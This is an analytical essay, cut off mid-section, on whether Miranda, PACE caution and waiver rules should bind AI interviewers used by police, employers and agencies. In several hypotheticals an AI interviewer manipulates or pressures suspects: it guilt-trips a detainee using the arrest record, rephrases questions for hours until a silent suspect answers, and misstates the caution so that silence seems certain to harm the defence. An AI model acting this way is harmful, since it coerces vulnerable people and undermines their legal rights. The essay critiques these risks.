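# Should AI that questions people face the legal limits placed on human interrogators?

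## What AI questioning is, and what limits human interrogators face

AI questioning is the use of software to question a person on behalf of a police force, an employer or a public agency. The software, or AI interviewer, now usually runs on a large language model, a program that is trained on vast amounts of text and can hold a conversation. It can therefore choose its next question based on the person's answer, whereas an online form follows a fixed list. The organisation that uses the software is the deployer, and usually another company built it. Human questioners face legal limits. Detectives have to tell arrested suspects that they may stay silent, courts throw out confessions that officers forced, and some laws restrict which lies questioners may tell or who may ask questions at all. Legislators and judges wrote those rules for human beings, and the question is whether they should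 apply to software unchanged, in a stricter form, or not at all.

Staff shortages have made the question practical. Austin, Texas, introduced an AI assistant to take crime reports in 2023, after residents complained of waiting weeks to report burglaries and minor assaults, according to American Police Beat's *Austin Police Department launches non-emergency artificial intelligence reporting system amid staffing shortage* (2023). In England and Wales, the police non-emergency number, 101, receives 20 million calls a year, and the Home Office's *AI to slash 101 wait times and free vital police time* reports that about a fifth of them belong with another body, such as a council. Salesforce's *Agentic case handling speeds nonemergency response for Thames Valley Police* advertises a 97% cut in the cost of each interaction, though that is a vendor's figure. Sir Brian Leveson, a former senior judge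 who reviewed the criminal courts of England and Wales, proposed in 2025 that police use more AI, including for interviews, according to *Should AI be helping police with their inquiries?* by the forensic psychologist Rebecca Milne and her colleague Brandon May (2026).

### Four jobs for software in an interview

Software can conduct an interview, suggest questions to the human who conducts it, transcribe it, or assess the person's answers or face. The software is the questioner only when it conducts the interview, but its other uses affect what a court later hears.

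Police already use software to interview people who report crimes. The Austin Police Department says its assistant, Case Service, conducts "a full interview" by voice, text or web, after which the report can enter the official offence database within hours. It accepts reports of theft, fraud, harassment, minor assault and similar matters from people aged 17 or over if the suspect has left the scene, but not reports of domestic violence. Versaterm, the company behind it, sells it as an "AI-guided investigative interview" whose questions adapt to the answers. Another American firm, TRULEO, goes further by offering software that questions witnesses. An officer at a car crash can send a witness to a phone line where the software asks the questions and drafts a statement, and detectives can open a number that residents near a crime scene can call or text anonymously. The company's announcement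 names no police force that uses either product, and the one department it mentions used a different tool, for summarising case files.

British forces have chosen a narrower use of AI. Police Professional's *Forces first in the UK to trial new AI virtual assistant* (2025) describes Bobbi, a chatbot that Thames Valley Police and Hampshire and Isle of Wight Constabulary launched in November 2025, which mostly answers questions and cannot be used to report a crime. It runs on Agentforce, Salesforce's platform for software agents, and draws its replies from 91 approved articles. If a person types something that suggests domestic abuse, stalking or sexual assault, Bobbi alerts a supervisor and offers a handover, in which a human operator takes over by live chat and receives a transcript and a summary. Reading Today's *Police reveal how AI chatbot is changing the way the public reports* (2026)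 gives the forces' own figures for the first six months: about 200 conversations a day, 45% of them closed without staff, and at least one high-risk incident flagged every day. The figures do not show whether people in the closed conversations were satisfied or gave up. Staffordshire Police, which was still installing Bobbi in May 2026, expected it to deal with up to 72% of enquiries (Ashdown, 2026, *This isn't about replacing the workforce with robots*), but the Thames Valley results do not support a number that high.

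The national system for 101 calls and the police system in Phoenix, Arizona, question callers only to sort their calls. The Home Office announced the 101 system in August 2026 after pilots in 15 forces. It asks callers why they are ringing, reads back its interpretation for them to accept or reject, and redirects matters that are not for the police. If the reason falls into a broad category, it asks further safeguarding questions. Calls go to the police if there is any doubt, and callers can always ask for a human. In Phoenix, conversational software has greeted non-emergency callers since August 2025, in 36 languages, according to the Phoenix Police Department's *AI-Powered Call Triage Coming to Phoenix PD Non-Emergency Line* (2025).

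Software that suggests questions is at the trial stage at most. *Responsible AI in criminal justice* (Calder, Oswald and colleagues, 2026) lists 15 tasks that language models could do for police in England and Wales within five years, many of them already in trials or proofs of concept. They include writing questions for a witness or victim of a given offence and spotting which elements of the offence a statement leaves out. Milne and May see a use for live prompts that steer officers away from leading questions (questions that suggest their own answer or introduce a fact the person has not mentioned), but they want more research first. Software also helps to train interviewers. In *Using large language model based AI suspects* (Li, Granhag and colleagues, 2026), trainees practised on simulated suspects, and there was preliminary evidence that the skill carried over to mock interviews.

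Transcription is further along. Norway's police conduct more than 150,000 interviews a year, and the Norwegian Police's *AI4Interviews* describes an app, now in testing, that records a witness at the scene and sends the audio to a speech-recognition service. The officer then checks the text and validates it as an official document. Problems arise when the software also writes the statement. Hertfordshire Constabulary tried this with recordings of video calls to victims of domestic abuse. The Open University's *Findings from an evaluation of the pilot application of AI* reports that the resulting statements were less readable than those officers wrote and included some "hallucinations", or invented content. Calder and colleagues explain that an invented line can make a weak case look strong enough to charge or, if the defence spots it, discredit a truthful witness and cause a sound case to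 fail.

An officer's instructions can do as much harm as a software error. *AI-generated statements condemned by the Court of Appeal* (Dolan and Hill, 2026) describes *R v Gibson*, in which an officer gave Microsoft Copilot the transcript of a victim's interview and asked for a statement tear-jerking enough to secure the highest sentence. By the time the Court of Appeal decided the case in September 2026, forces in England and Wales had paused the use of AI in court statements, according to *UK Police Were Found Using AI in Court Statements* (International Business Times UK, 2026).

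AI can judge answers by searching recordings for useful passages or by trying to detect lies. American detectives are testing the first kind of software. Axios' *What AI means for the future of policing* (2026) counted 12 agencies trying Longeye, which searches interviews and jail phone calls. The Indiana Lawyer's *Detectives test out a potential crime-fighting partner* adds that Longeye links each finding to its source, so a detective can check it. Even VIDIZMO, which sells interview analysis, calls lie detection a "far more troubled idea". An EU-funded project, iBorderCtrl, had an animated border guard question volunteers and score their faces for deceit, but it ended in 2019 without going into service. In China, a software engineer told journalists in 2021 about installing emotion-reading cameras in police stations in Xinjiang.

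No police force is known to let software question suspects in custody, meaning where a reasonable person would not feel free to leave. The Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice's *United States of America* (2025) lists American police tools that draft reports, predict crime, match faces and detect gunshots, but none that question suspects. The early priorities of PoliceAI, the £75 million national centre for England and Wales that opened in June 2026, are digital evidence, deepfakes and retail crime, according to the UK government's *PoliceAI to speed up investigations and fight crime*. China may be closest to letting software question suspects. Zhan and Qiu's *Risks of AI-Embedded Investigative Interrogations and Regulatory Frameworks* treats AI in interrogation rooms as a present concern, but its main example is software that assists officers with cases. Zhou, Song and colleagues'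 *Research and Exploration of an Intelligent Interrogation Transcription System for Public Security* (2025) describes a system, designed at Nanjing Police University, that transcribes interrogations while officers ask the questions.

### Why the law limits interrogators

The most familiar reason for limits is that pressure produces false confessions. In 2018 Thomas Perez called the police in Fontana, California, about his missing father. Officers questioned him for about 17 hours and told him that his father was dead. Perez confessed to killing him, but his father was alive. Brickey (2026) uses the case in *Police And AI* to show how much latitude American officers still have.

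Reliability cannot be the only reason for these limits, because courts also exclude forced confessions that turn out to be true. Another reason is respect for the person, which means the state should prove its case with its own evidence and not use the accused as the means of conviction. A third is the imbalance of power, since the police choose the room and the hour and decide how much the suspect learns about the evidence. Excluding forced confessions also removes an officer's motive for forcing them. These reasons apply unevenly to software. An innocent person can confess falsely to a program, just as to a detective. But software has no career to damage and no stake in winning a case, so a rule meant to deter abuse has to make the deployer bear the loss.

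The legal limits on human interrogators apply mainly to interrogation, meaning state questioning, or its equivalent, that is likely to draw out an incriminating answer.

- The privilege against self-incrimination bars the state from compelling people to give testimony that could convict them, and the right to silence is its everyday form.
- Police must give a warning before they question a suspect in custody: the Miranda warnings in the United States, after a 1966 Supreme Court decision, and the caution in England and Wales, with similar duties under EU law.
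- A suspect may claim the right to silence or to a lawyer (invocation) or give it up (waiver), and in the United States a clear invocation obliges the police to stop.
- American courts apply a voluntariness test, which excludes a confession if official pressure overbore the person's will, while English courts exclude confessions that officers obtained by oppression or in circumstances likely to make them unreliable.
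- American courts have let officers present faked forensic evidence, invented witness statements and sham polygraph results, as *Truth and Technology*, a study of deepfakes in interrogation, sets out, whereas English judges have excluded confessions that officers won by lying about the evidence.
- Some rules govern who may ask: once prosecutors have charged an American defendant, for instance, police may not send an undercover agent to draw out statements about that charge.

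### Accusing and asking

Within these limits, interrogators have followed two different methods. Accusatory questioning presumes guilt and seeks a confession. Its best-known form, used by American police for decades, is the Reid method, named after John Reid, a Chicago policeman who became a polygraph examiner. It starts with a fairly neutral interview in which the investigator watches the person's speech and posture for signs of lying. If the investigator decides the person is lying, a nine-step interrogation follows. The investigator declares that the evidence shows guilt, suggests a motive that makes the crime seem morally excusable, cuts off denials, and then asks the person to choose between two versions of the crime, such as planned or impulsive. Choosing either one is an admission. The remaining steps turn that admission into a full confession, first spoken and then written.

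The Reid method depends on an early judgement that the person is lying, and people are poor at detecting lies. In pooled experiments they were right about 54% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Investigators will therefore put some innocent people through a procedure designed to wear down denials. The method's defenders answer that trained investigators do better than the students in such experiments, and that false confessions come from officers who break Reid's own rules, for example by making threats or promises.

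British police once questioned suspects in a similar spirit. Courts freed the Guildford Four in 1989 and the Birmingham Six in 1991, after both groups had spent some 15 years or more in prison for IRA bombings in cases that relied on confessions. By then police routinely recorded interviews, so researchers could study ordinary cases. The Home Office commissioned John Baldwin, a legal scholar, to study more than 600 interviews with suspects. His 1992 report, as Milne and May summarise it, showed officers assuming guilt and looking for confirmation of it. The approach produced few confessions. Only about 20 suspects changed their story substantially during the interview, and Baldwin credited the officer's persuasion in fewer than half of those cases. Most people who confessed had been ready to do so from the start.

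The police service responded with PEACE, a model of the information-gathering interview, which seeks an open account instead of a confession. The letters stand for planning and preparation, engage and explain, account, closure, and evaluation. The officer explains the purpose of the interview, asks for an uninterrupted account, follows up with open questions, and only then challenges whatever conflicts with the evidence. Forces across England and Wales began training in it in the early 1990s. A national evaluation by Milne and Colin Clarke in 2001 still found serious deficits, and later research attributes these to time pressure and police culture as well as poor training. Software is never short of time and could follow the PEACE stages in every interview, but it could follow a confession-seeking script just as faithfully. The deployer's choice of method therefore matters more than any tendency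 of the software.

### Who faces the questions, and what silence costs them

Suspects have the strongest legal protection, and AI interviewers have not yet questioned them. Staying silent is less risky for them in the United States than in England and Wales. US prosecutors generally may not use a suspect's silence after a warning as evidence of guilt. In England and Wales, a 1994 Act lets courts draw an adverse inference when defendants rely at trial on a fact they could reasonably have mentioned during questioning.

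Witnesses, including victims, usually have no duty to talk to the police, although a court can order them to testify. But a victim who refuses to talk risks that the crime won't be investigated. If the only quick way to report a burglary is through an AI interviewer, a victim who declines to talk to it may have to wait weeks or give up on reporting.

Job candidates may decline any question, and the employer may then hire someone else. The privilege against self-incrimination restrains the state, so it gives candidates little help against private companies, some of which now use software to conduct first interviews.

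Benefit claimants are in the hardest position. An agency can require information as a condition of payment, so a claimant who refuses to answer a caseworker, or one of the AI phone agents that agencies have begun to try, can lose the money for rent and food. Answering is also risky, because a false statement to a benefits office can be a crime and a true one can reveal an earlier overpayment. In a routine call, nobody will have given the claimant a warning.

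## When a machine's questions count as interrogation

American law does not require anyone to warn that claimant, because the duty to warn arises only when the questioner acts for the state, the person is in custody, and the exchange amounts to interrogation. If any of these conditions is missing, prosecutors can generally use the answers even if nobody mentioned a right to silence. *Miranda v. Arizona* (1966) refers to "questioning initiated by law enforcement officers", and the justices had people in mind. Software can meet all three conditions, but most of the AI interviewers that police now use fall outside the rule because the person being questioned can hang up and so is not in custody.

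### Custody

Judges decide whether someone was in custody by looking at all the circumstances of the questioning and asking whether a reasonable person would have felt free to leave. Someone who reports a bar fight to Austin's AI assistant from home is not in custody, even if the conversation turns to who threw the first punch. This is true even when the questioner already suspects the person. In *Beckwith v. United States* (1976), the U.S. Supreme Court held that a tax agent investigating possible crimes did not have to give Miranda warnings to a taxpayer who was not in custody.

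A prisoner under questioning is not always in custody in the Miranda sense. In *Howes v. Fields* (2012), two armed sheriff's deputies questioned Randall Fields, a Michigan prisoner, for between five and seven hours about a sex offence against a child. They gave no Miranda warnings but told him he could go back to his cell whenever he wanted, and he eventually confessed. The U.S. Supreme Court held that he was not in custody. The majority reasoned that a serving prisoner does not feel the shock of a fresh arrest, is unlikely to talk in the hope of going home soon, and knows that his questioners probably cannot change his sentence.

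So a convicted prisoner who answers an AI interviewer on a tablet that he can switch off is probably not in custody. Someone whom police arrested an hour ago is, since each of those reasons supports the opposite conclusion in his case. He cannot leave, and may well believe that answering is the quickest way out. A deployer might argue that a suspect alone with a screen feels none of the pressure that worried the Miranda Court, but that argument is weak while the police are holding him. A stop button on the tablet would be evidence that his answers were voluntary, but it would not let him leave.

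### What counts as interrogation

The leading definition of interrogation comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Rhode Island v. Innis* (1980). Police in Providence had arrested Innis, whom a taxi driver had identified as the man who robbed him with a sawn-off shotgun. Innis asked for a lawyer. On the way to the station, one officer remarked to another that there was a school for handicapped children nearby, and God forbid one of them should find the gun. Innis interrupted and led the officers to the gun.

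The Court held that interrogation covers express questioning and its "functional equivalent", meaning any words or actions, beyond the routine of arrest and custody, that the police should know are reasonably likely to draw an incriminating response. An incriminating response is anything the prosecution may want to use at trial, so a denial that turns out to be false counts. The majority decided that the remarks in the car were not interrogation, because they were brief and offhand and nothing suggested that the officers knew Innis was especially open to an appeal about disabled children. Justice Marshall accepted the definition but was "utterly at a loss" to see how the majority reached that result, since he could scarcely imagine a stronger appeal to a suspect's conscience.

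An AI interviewer that asks an arrested man where he hid the gun is interrogating him, whatever anyone knew or intended, because the question is express. Cases are harder when the software has another purpose. Suppose a police force puts a tablet in each cell so that detainees can order meals, report medical problems and ask how long they will have to wait. Questions about food are a routine part of custody. But suppose a detainee types that he can't sleep, and the language model, which has access to the arrest record, replies that the waiting must be even harder for the victim's parents. That reply is close to the remark in the police car, except that no officer made it.

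No American court appears to have ruled on whose knowledge counts in deciding whether someone should have known that such a reply might draw a confession. The officer on shift may know only that the tablet is switched on. The agency chose the product, approved its instructions and decided which records it could read. The vendor may have seen how the model behaves with thousands of other users.

The wording of *Innis* supports asking what the agency should have known, not just the officer on shift. The U.S. Supreme Court referred to what "the police" should know, and added in a footnote that a police practice designed to draw out incriminating answers will rarely fall outside the definition of interrogation. Putting a chatbot in every cell is a police practice, even if the officer on shift knows little about it. If only that officer's knowledge counted, a force could avoid the rule by keeping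 its staff ignorant. The Court had already refused to limit interrogation to express questions, partly because such a limit would reward the police for devising indirect methods.

The police can reply that the majority in *Innis* also accepted that officers cannot be held accountable for the unforeseeable results of their words, and nobody can foresee every sentence a language model will produce. But the definition requires only that an incriminating response be reasonably likely, and a force can test for that by asking volunteers to play detainees in a few hundred conversations and reading the transcripts. If one in ten drifts towards the offence, the force knows of the risk, and if it never ran the test, a judge can fairly say that it should have known.

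The vendor's knowledge is harder to attribute to the police, because a company that only sells software is not part of the police. A court could reasonably treat the agency as knowing whatever the vendor disclosed and whatever a careful buyer would have learned by asking, since a narrower rule would give police forces a reason not to ask.

Under *Innis*, a remark can also become interrogation if the police know that the suspect is unusually susceptible to a certain kind of persuasion. Chief Justice Burger objected that few officers are competent to judge this in the time they have. His objection is weaker when the software works from the custody record, the medical notes and everything the detainee has typed that night. A police force that gives the model these records will struggle to claim that it did not know what they contained.

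Justice Stevens, who dissented, would have avoided most of these difficulties by asking whether the words appeared, to a reasonable person in the suspect's position, to call for a response. This test does not depend on what anyone knew, and nearly every message in a chat window would meet it, since the window has a box for the reply. The test is broad, and it is not the law. But a deployer could apply it in advance, whereas the current test requires guessing what a judge will later decide the police should have known.

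### Questioners who were not police officers

The *Innis* definition refers to the police, but courts have applied the privilege to other official questioners. In *Mathis v. United States* (1968), a U.S. Supreme Court case, a tax agent visited a man in a Florida prison and asked him to identify his tax returns without giving any warnings. His answers helped convict him of claiming false refunds. The government argued that this was a routine tax inquiry, which might never have led to a prosecution, and that the man was in prison for something else. The Court rejected both arguments. The agent had admitted that his work could always end in a criminal case, and the full criminal investigation began eight days after his last visit. Justice White objected that the interview was no different from thousands of civil tax inquiries every year.

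*Howes* later narrowed *Mathis*, because the justices made clear that a prisoner must be in custody in the Miranda sense before warnings are required. An official still cannot avoid the duty to warn by calling the questions administrative, and the same should hold for an agency that uses software to ask them.

The U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Estelle v. Smith* (1981) shows that the later use of the answers also matters. A Texas judge had ordered a psychiatric examination to determine whether Ernest Smith, who was charged with murder, was fit to stand trial. The psychiatrist, James Grigson, interviewed him in jail for about 90 minutes without giving him any warning and found him fit. After the jury convicted Smith, prosecutors called Grigson as their only witness at the sentencing hearing. He testified that Smith was a severe sociopath who would offend again, and the jury's findings made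 a death sentence mandatory.

The Court upheld the lower courts' decision to set the sentence aside. It called it "immaterial" that a psychiatrist, not a police officer, had asked the questions, because Grigson became essentially like an agent of the state once he testified for the prosecution. No Fifth Amendment problem would have arisen if the state had used his findings only to decide whether Smith was fit for trial. The justices added that they were not setting a rule for every interview that might inform a sentence.

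Jails could easily put software in Grigson's position by having it ask new arrivals about their mental health, drug use and history of violence. This raises no difficulty while the answers stay with medical staff. But if prosecutors then use them to show guilt or dangerousness, they will be relying on answers that someone in custody gave without a warning. Moving from one use to the other is also easier than it was in 1974, when Grigson had to take the stand and explain himself, because a chatbot leaves a full transcript that anyone with access can forward.

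All these questioners were human. Kristen Thomasen, a Canadian law professor, considered machine questioners in a working draft, *Liar, Liar, Pants on Fire!*, and in the published version, *Examining the Constitutionality of Robot Enhanced Interrogation* (2016). Her example was an animated border guard that questions travellers at a kiosk. In the draft, she assumed that courts would treat such a robot as a state agent, by analogy with sniffer dogs. A dog reaches its own conclusion about a bag from the scent, but courts in the United States and Canada still treat the sniff as an act of the state.

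Thomasen argued that robot questioning by itself fits within existing law. If a suspect in custody receives the warnings, from an officer or the robot, a court would probably admit the confession. People may open up more readily to a machine, but that alone would not make a confession inadmissible, because the law already lets interrogators use a good deal of psychological persuasion. She worried instead about the sensors, which might extract knowledge from a person who had chosen to stay silent.

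Her argument about state agency still looks right, since it would be odd if the police were responsible for a police dog's sniff but not for their own software. But she also assumed that designers could make threats and improper promises impossible. That was plausible for the scripted avatars of the time, but a language model composes its own sentences, and its developers can make threats unlikely but cannot rule them out. Existing doctrine can therefore cover the machine, but a court has no reason to presume that the machine followed the rules.

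### The duty to investigate in England and Wales

Police in England must caution suspects even outside custody. The codes of practice issued with the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 (PACE) require the caution once there are grounds to suspect someone of an offence, before officers ask about it, if a court may hear the answers. Those grounds can appear halfway through a conversation. A householder reporting a burglary might mention that he hit the burglar with a spade after the man had fallen over. A trained officer would stop there and give the caution. An AI interviewer that takes crime reports has to recognise when such grounds appear, or hand over to someone who can.

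Section 67(9) of the Act also requires anyone outside the police who is "charged with the duty of investigating offences" to have regard to the codes. The Fraud Advisory Panel, a counter-fraud charity, gives examples in its guide *Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984* (2020), including the Serious Fraud Office, the tax authority, trading standards officers, store detectives and RSPCA inspectors, who investigate cruelty to animals.

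Privately employed investigators can still fall within the section. In *Joy v Federation Against Copyright Theft* (1993), the court held that the codes applied to anti-piracy investigators who were in effect private individuals. The Court of Appeal held in *Bayliss* the same year that whether store detectives are covered depends on the facts, including the terms of their contract with the shop. In *Regina v Dhorajiwala* (2010), where a shop worker had confessed to civilian investigators, the Court of Appeal held that the prosecution had to show that the interview did not contravene section 76, the rule against oppressive and unreliable confessions. A duty to "have regard to" the codes is weaker than a duty to obey them, and a breach does not automatically exclude the evidence. The judge decides whether using it would make the trial unfair.

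Software is not a person and cannot be charged with a duty, so the duty must fall on the people or organisation behind it. If a retailer replaces its store detectives with an AI interviewer, somebody is still investigating theft. Following *Bayliss*, a court would probably look at the contracts to decide whether the duty lies with the retailer, the vendor or both.

The section also disadvantages suspects. As the 1994 Act on inferences from silence went through Parliament, ministers disclosed that silence before store detectives could draw the same adverse comment at trial as silence before the police, according to Statewatch's *Law*, a news brief from a civil-liberties group. A shop worker who refuses to answer questions from the retailer's software might therefore face adverse comment too.

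### Private questioners and chatbot logs

American law has no equivalent of section 67(9). Because the privilege binds only the state, a store guard or an employer's investigator can question someone behind a closed door without a warning, and prosecutors can use what the person said. The privilege does apply when a private party acts as the state's instrument. To decide that, judges consider whether officials requested the questioning, or knew of it and went along, and whether the questioner meant to help the police or had other purposes. A company does not become a state agent merely by handing over old logs, but it probably does if detectives write the questions for its chatbot. A standing arrangement, in which a retailer forwards every suspicious conversation and the police suggest better prompts, falls between these cases and would be worth litigating.

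General-purpose chatbots are even further from interrogation, because users start the conversation for their own reasons. The Miranda Court expressly exempted volunteered statements from its rules. Prosecutors have begun to use chatbot logs as they would search histories or text messages, and *When Conversations with AI Become Evidence* (Malkin, 2026) describes several cases. When the authorities charged Jonathan Rinderknecht with starting the Palisades fire in Los Angeles, they cited his question to ChatGPT about whether a person is at fault if their cigarettes start a fire. Ja-Zion Robertson, a Virginia teenager sentenced to 25 years for murder, had asked Snapchat's chatbot about shooting people who came onto his property with hostile intent.

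In February 2026, Judge Jed Rakoff of the federal court in Manhattan issued the first American ruling on whether a defendant can keep conversations with a chatbot from prosecutors. *United States of America v. Bradley Heppner* (2026) involved about 31 documents recording Heppner's exchanges with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. Prosecutors had charged Heppner, a company executive, with defrauding investors of more than $150 million. After learning that he was the target of the investigation, he had used Claude to outline his possible defences, and FBI agents seized the documents from his home under a search warrant.

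Heppner's lawyers claimed attorney-client privilege, which protects confidential communications with a lawyer for the purpose of legal advice. Rakoff rejected the claim for three reasons. First, Claude is not an attorney. Second, the conversations were not confidential, because Anthropic's privacy policy allowed the company to collect them and disclose them to third parties, including government authorities. Third, Heppner had not used Claude to get legal advice in the relevant sense, because his lawyers had not told him to use it and Claude disclaims giving such advice. Rakoff called this third point a closer call and wrote that if counsel had directed the work, Claude might arguably have counted as the lawyer's agent. He also denied protection under the work-product doctrine, which covers material that lawyers or their agents prepare for litigation.

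The ruling did not concern the privilege against self-incrimination, which would have given Heppner little help because nobody compelled him to type and the agents took documents that already existed. The ruling also does not settle the argument over lawyers' work product. AI Law Wiki's *United States v Heppner* pairs it with *Warner v. Gilbarco*, in which another court protected material that a litigant had prepared with AI. Berman (2026), in *A.I. Documents Deemed Not Privileged*, cites a press report that Rakoff suggested the documents could be problematic if prosecutors used them at trial.

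### One theft and three questioners

Suppose a shop assistant is suspected of taking phones that are missing from the stockroom. Three machines each ask her whether she was in the stockroom on Friday night, whether she took the phones, and where they are now.

If the police arrest her and a tablet in her cell questions her before an officer does, all three conditions hold in the United States. Without warnings and a valid waiver, prosecutors therefore cannot use her answers to prove their case. This assumes she knows the tablet belongs to the police, because a separate exception covers disguised questioners. In England and Wales, she is a suspect in police detention, so she must receive the caution before the questions begin.

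Suppose that nobody has arrested her, and the shop's own chatbot asks the questions and sends its logs to the police. In the United States she is owed no Miranda warning, because she could close the window and go home and so is not in custody. This is true even if detectives supplied the wording, making the shop their agent. The shop's status as an agent would matter under other rules, such as the voluntariness test or the ban on drawing statements from a charged defendant without her lawyer. In England and Wales the result depends on what the chatbot is for. If the shop uses it to investigate theft by staff, section 67(9) probably applies, in which case the shop should have cautioned her and a judge may exclude her answers. If it is a customer-service assistant whose conversation with her turned to theft, probably nobody had a duty to investigate.

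Finally, she goes home and asks a consumer chatbot what sentence she could face. To give a better answer, it asks her the same three things, and she tells it everything. Neither country's rules required a warning, because no investigator was questioning her. Police who obtain the log lawfully can read the whole exchange, and a prosecutor can present it to the jury.

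## The right to silence when software asks

Suppose the police have arrested the shop assistant over the missing phones, and a tablet is about to interview her. The rules come from cases about human detectives, and they apply at each stage of the interview, from the warning to any attempt she makes to end it.

### The warning

Before questioning a suspect in custody, an American detective must tell her that she may stay silent, that prosecutors can use what she says, that she may have a lawyer present, and that she will get one free if she cannot pay. The U.S. Supreme Court has fixed the content of this warning but not its wording. *The Miranda App* (Ferguson and Leo, 2017) reports that American police use almost 400 versions and that some Spanish translations leave out the right to silence or the right to a lawyer. Software could easily do better by giving everyone the same complete text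 and recording that it did so. A mistranslation would reach every suspect who speaks that language, but one correction would fix it everywhere.

Detectives can also weaken a warning without leaving anything out. Ferguson and Leo, two American law professors, describe how some detectives chat with suspects first to get them used to answering, present the warnings as paperwork, or hint that a suspect who gives her side will do better in court. A program with a fixed script does none of this, but a language model instructed to put people at ease could do all of it unless the deployer makes it give the warning before any small talk.

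Ferguson and Leo would have an app explain suspects' rights instead of a detective. An officer would hand the suspect a phone or tablet, and the app would explain each right through video, animation and text, including what a defence lawyer does and how a jury might come to hear the suspect's statement. No police force had used such an app when they wrote. They want one mainly because of a conflict of interest that the law professor Yale Kamisar pointed out in 1965, a year before *Miranda*. He thought it was too much to expect "even our best officers" to explain the very rights that would frustrate them.

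An AI interviewer that gives the warning and then asks the questions brings that conflict back. The deployer bought the software to get statements, and if it judges the software by how many interviews it completes, the developers have a reason to make the warning quick and easy to dismiss. So the argument for the app supports giving the warning through a separate program, controlled by someone other than the investigators.

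### Whether she understands it

A machine can recite a warning perfectly to someone who does not understand it. This matters because the U.S. Supreme Court has held that a suspect's full comprehension of her rights is enough to dispel the coercion inherent in interrogation, and the studies that Ferguson and Leo collect suggest that many suspects fall well short of that. Understanding the right to a lawyer takes roughly the reading ability of a 13-year-old, and understanding the offer of a free lawyer takes that of a 15-year-old. In a sample of 75 psychiatric inpatients, three-fifths misunderstood at least one right. People with intellectual disabilities understood the right to silence only 22% of the time. Most of the children aged 15 or under whom the psychologist Thomas Grisso tested misunderstood at least one warning. Simpler wording does not always help, because warnings written for juveniles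 tend to be longer and so harder to take in.

The standard warnings also leave common mistakes uncorrected, such as the belief that prosecutors can use a suspect's silence against them. In a study of 385 American warnings, only 7% stated that questioning would stop at once if suspects claimed their rights, and none stated that silence could not be evidence of guilt.

Ferguson and Leo propose testing the suspect's understanding before the interview starts. The app would ask her to say in her own words whether she has to talk to the police, time her progress through each part, and flag slow or inconsistent answers for experts and judges. A language model should be good at this kind of exchange. If the shop assistant replies that keeping quiet will make her look guilty at trial, the model can correct her and ask again. Some detectives already check understanding this way, but a detective who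 wants a confession has little reason to make sure the suspect understands.

Ferguson and Leo admit that some suspects will agree to every prompt to hide their confusion, and that most people skip the small print on a screen. Someone who has spent decades in prison and never held a tablet may learn less from the app than from an officer, so they would keep the traditional warning available. They report no trial of their design, so nobody can yet say whether suspects would understand more with it.

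The design would also create a new problem, because the app might ask about alcohol, mental illness and past dealings with the police to help experts judge the suspect's competence later. If police have arrested a driver for drunk driving, asking her about alcohol before she has waived her rights is probably interrogation.

If the shop assistant fails the test, the software should not start the questions, and an officer or a lawyer should take over. Current practice is looser, since a detective can carry on and leave lawyers to argue, often months later, about what she understood.

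### The waiver

American law lets a suspect give up the right to silence without saying so, as the U.S. Supreme Court held in *Berghuis v. Thompkins* (2010). Two Michigan officers questioned Van Chester Thompkins about a fatal shooting. He read one of the Miranda warnings aloud but refused to sign a form acknowledging them. For 2 hours and 45 minutes he said almost nothing beyond occasional short answers such as "yeah" or "I don't know". Then a detective asked whether he believed in God, whether he prayed, and whether he prayed for forgiveness "for shooting that boy down". He answered yes each time. The jury heard these answers, and he is serving life without parole.

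By five votes to four, the Court held that Thompkins had not invoked his right, because he never said that he wanted to stay silent or did not want to talk, and that his answer about forgiveness waived it. Once prosecutors show that a suspect received and understood the warning, any uncoerced answer counts as a waiver, and the police don't need a waiver before they start questioning. Justice Sotomayor objected in dissent that suspects must now speak to invoke their right to silence, and warned that the ruling encourages the police to question an unresponsive person at length in the hope of one damaging reply.

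Her warning applies more strongly to software. The detective described the session as "nearly a monologue", and few people can keep that up for long. An AI interviewer can rephrase the same question for hours at almost no cost, until the shop assistant, after ignoring forty messages, finally types "yes". A court might find that the length of the session made the assistant's answer involuntary, but the majority in *Berghuis* did not consider three hours of questioning inherently coercive.

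The deployer can remove this danger by requiring an express waiver. Ferguson and Leo's app would offer only two choices, to waive or to invoke, and an AI interviewer could refuse to start until the suspect had picked one. It could also end the session after two or three unanswered questions. Neither step would be unusual, since Sotomayor cited police manuals that tell officers to get a waiver before questioning, and one that treats silence as invoking the right.

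The majority argued that questioning could start without a waiver because a suspect learns from the questions and can then make a better-informed choice. But software can give her that information before it asks anything, by telling her what the interview will cover.

### Silence in England and the European Union

In England, the police caution would give the shop assistant a reason to talk. It tells her that she does not have to say anything, but that keeping back something she later relies on in court may harm her defence. The second part reflects section 34 of the Criminal Justice and Public Order Act 1994, which allows a jury to draw an adverse inference from silence. If she says nothing at the police station and then testifies that her manager told her to move the phones, the jury may infer that she made this up after the interview, provided it was reasonable to expect her to mention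 it at the time. The jury cannot convict on that inference alone, and cannot draw it at all if the police questioned her at the station without first giving her the chance to consult a solicitor.

This section covers a suspect "questioned under caution by a constable", or by someone else with a duty to investigate offences, and a tablet is neither. Prosecutors could argue that the constable is asking the questions through the tablet, as he might through an interpreter, although a language model, unlike an interpreter, chooses its own questions. No English court appears to have decided the point.

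Even if the section applies, the jury would have to consider whether it was reasonable to expect the suspect to explain her defence to an AI interviewer. A suspect who refuses to talk to it and asks for an officer has an innocent explanation for her silence. The fairest approach would be for Parliament to enact a rule, which could be one sentence long, that silence in an AI interview never counts against anyone.

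It is also risky to let a language model paraphrase the caution. The codes of practice expect officers to explain it in their own words if a suspect seems not to understand. A model that did the same might tell the suspect that silence *will* harm their defence, which is false and pressures them to talk. The deployer should therefore approve the explanations in advance.

Unlike section 34, Directive 2016/343 on the presumption of innocence, which binds most EU states, bars the use of silence against suspects or as evidence that they committed the offence, although judges may take cooperation into account in sentencing. A company that sold the same AI interviewer in London and Paris would need different warnings, since the English one would mislead a French suspect about the consequences of silence.

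Neither the directive nor English law requires the police to stop questioning a suspect who stays silent. English officers may ask every question on their list even if the suspect answers "no comment" to each, partly because section 34 makes the questions a chance to put forward a defence. A request for a solicitor, however, normally delays the interview.

### "Maybe I shouldn't talk about this"

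Twenty minutes into the interview, the shop assistant types these words. In the United States, police must stop questioning a person who clearly asks them to, so the result depends on whether this request is clear enough.

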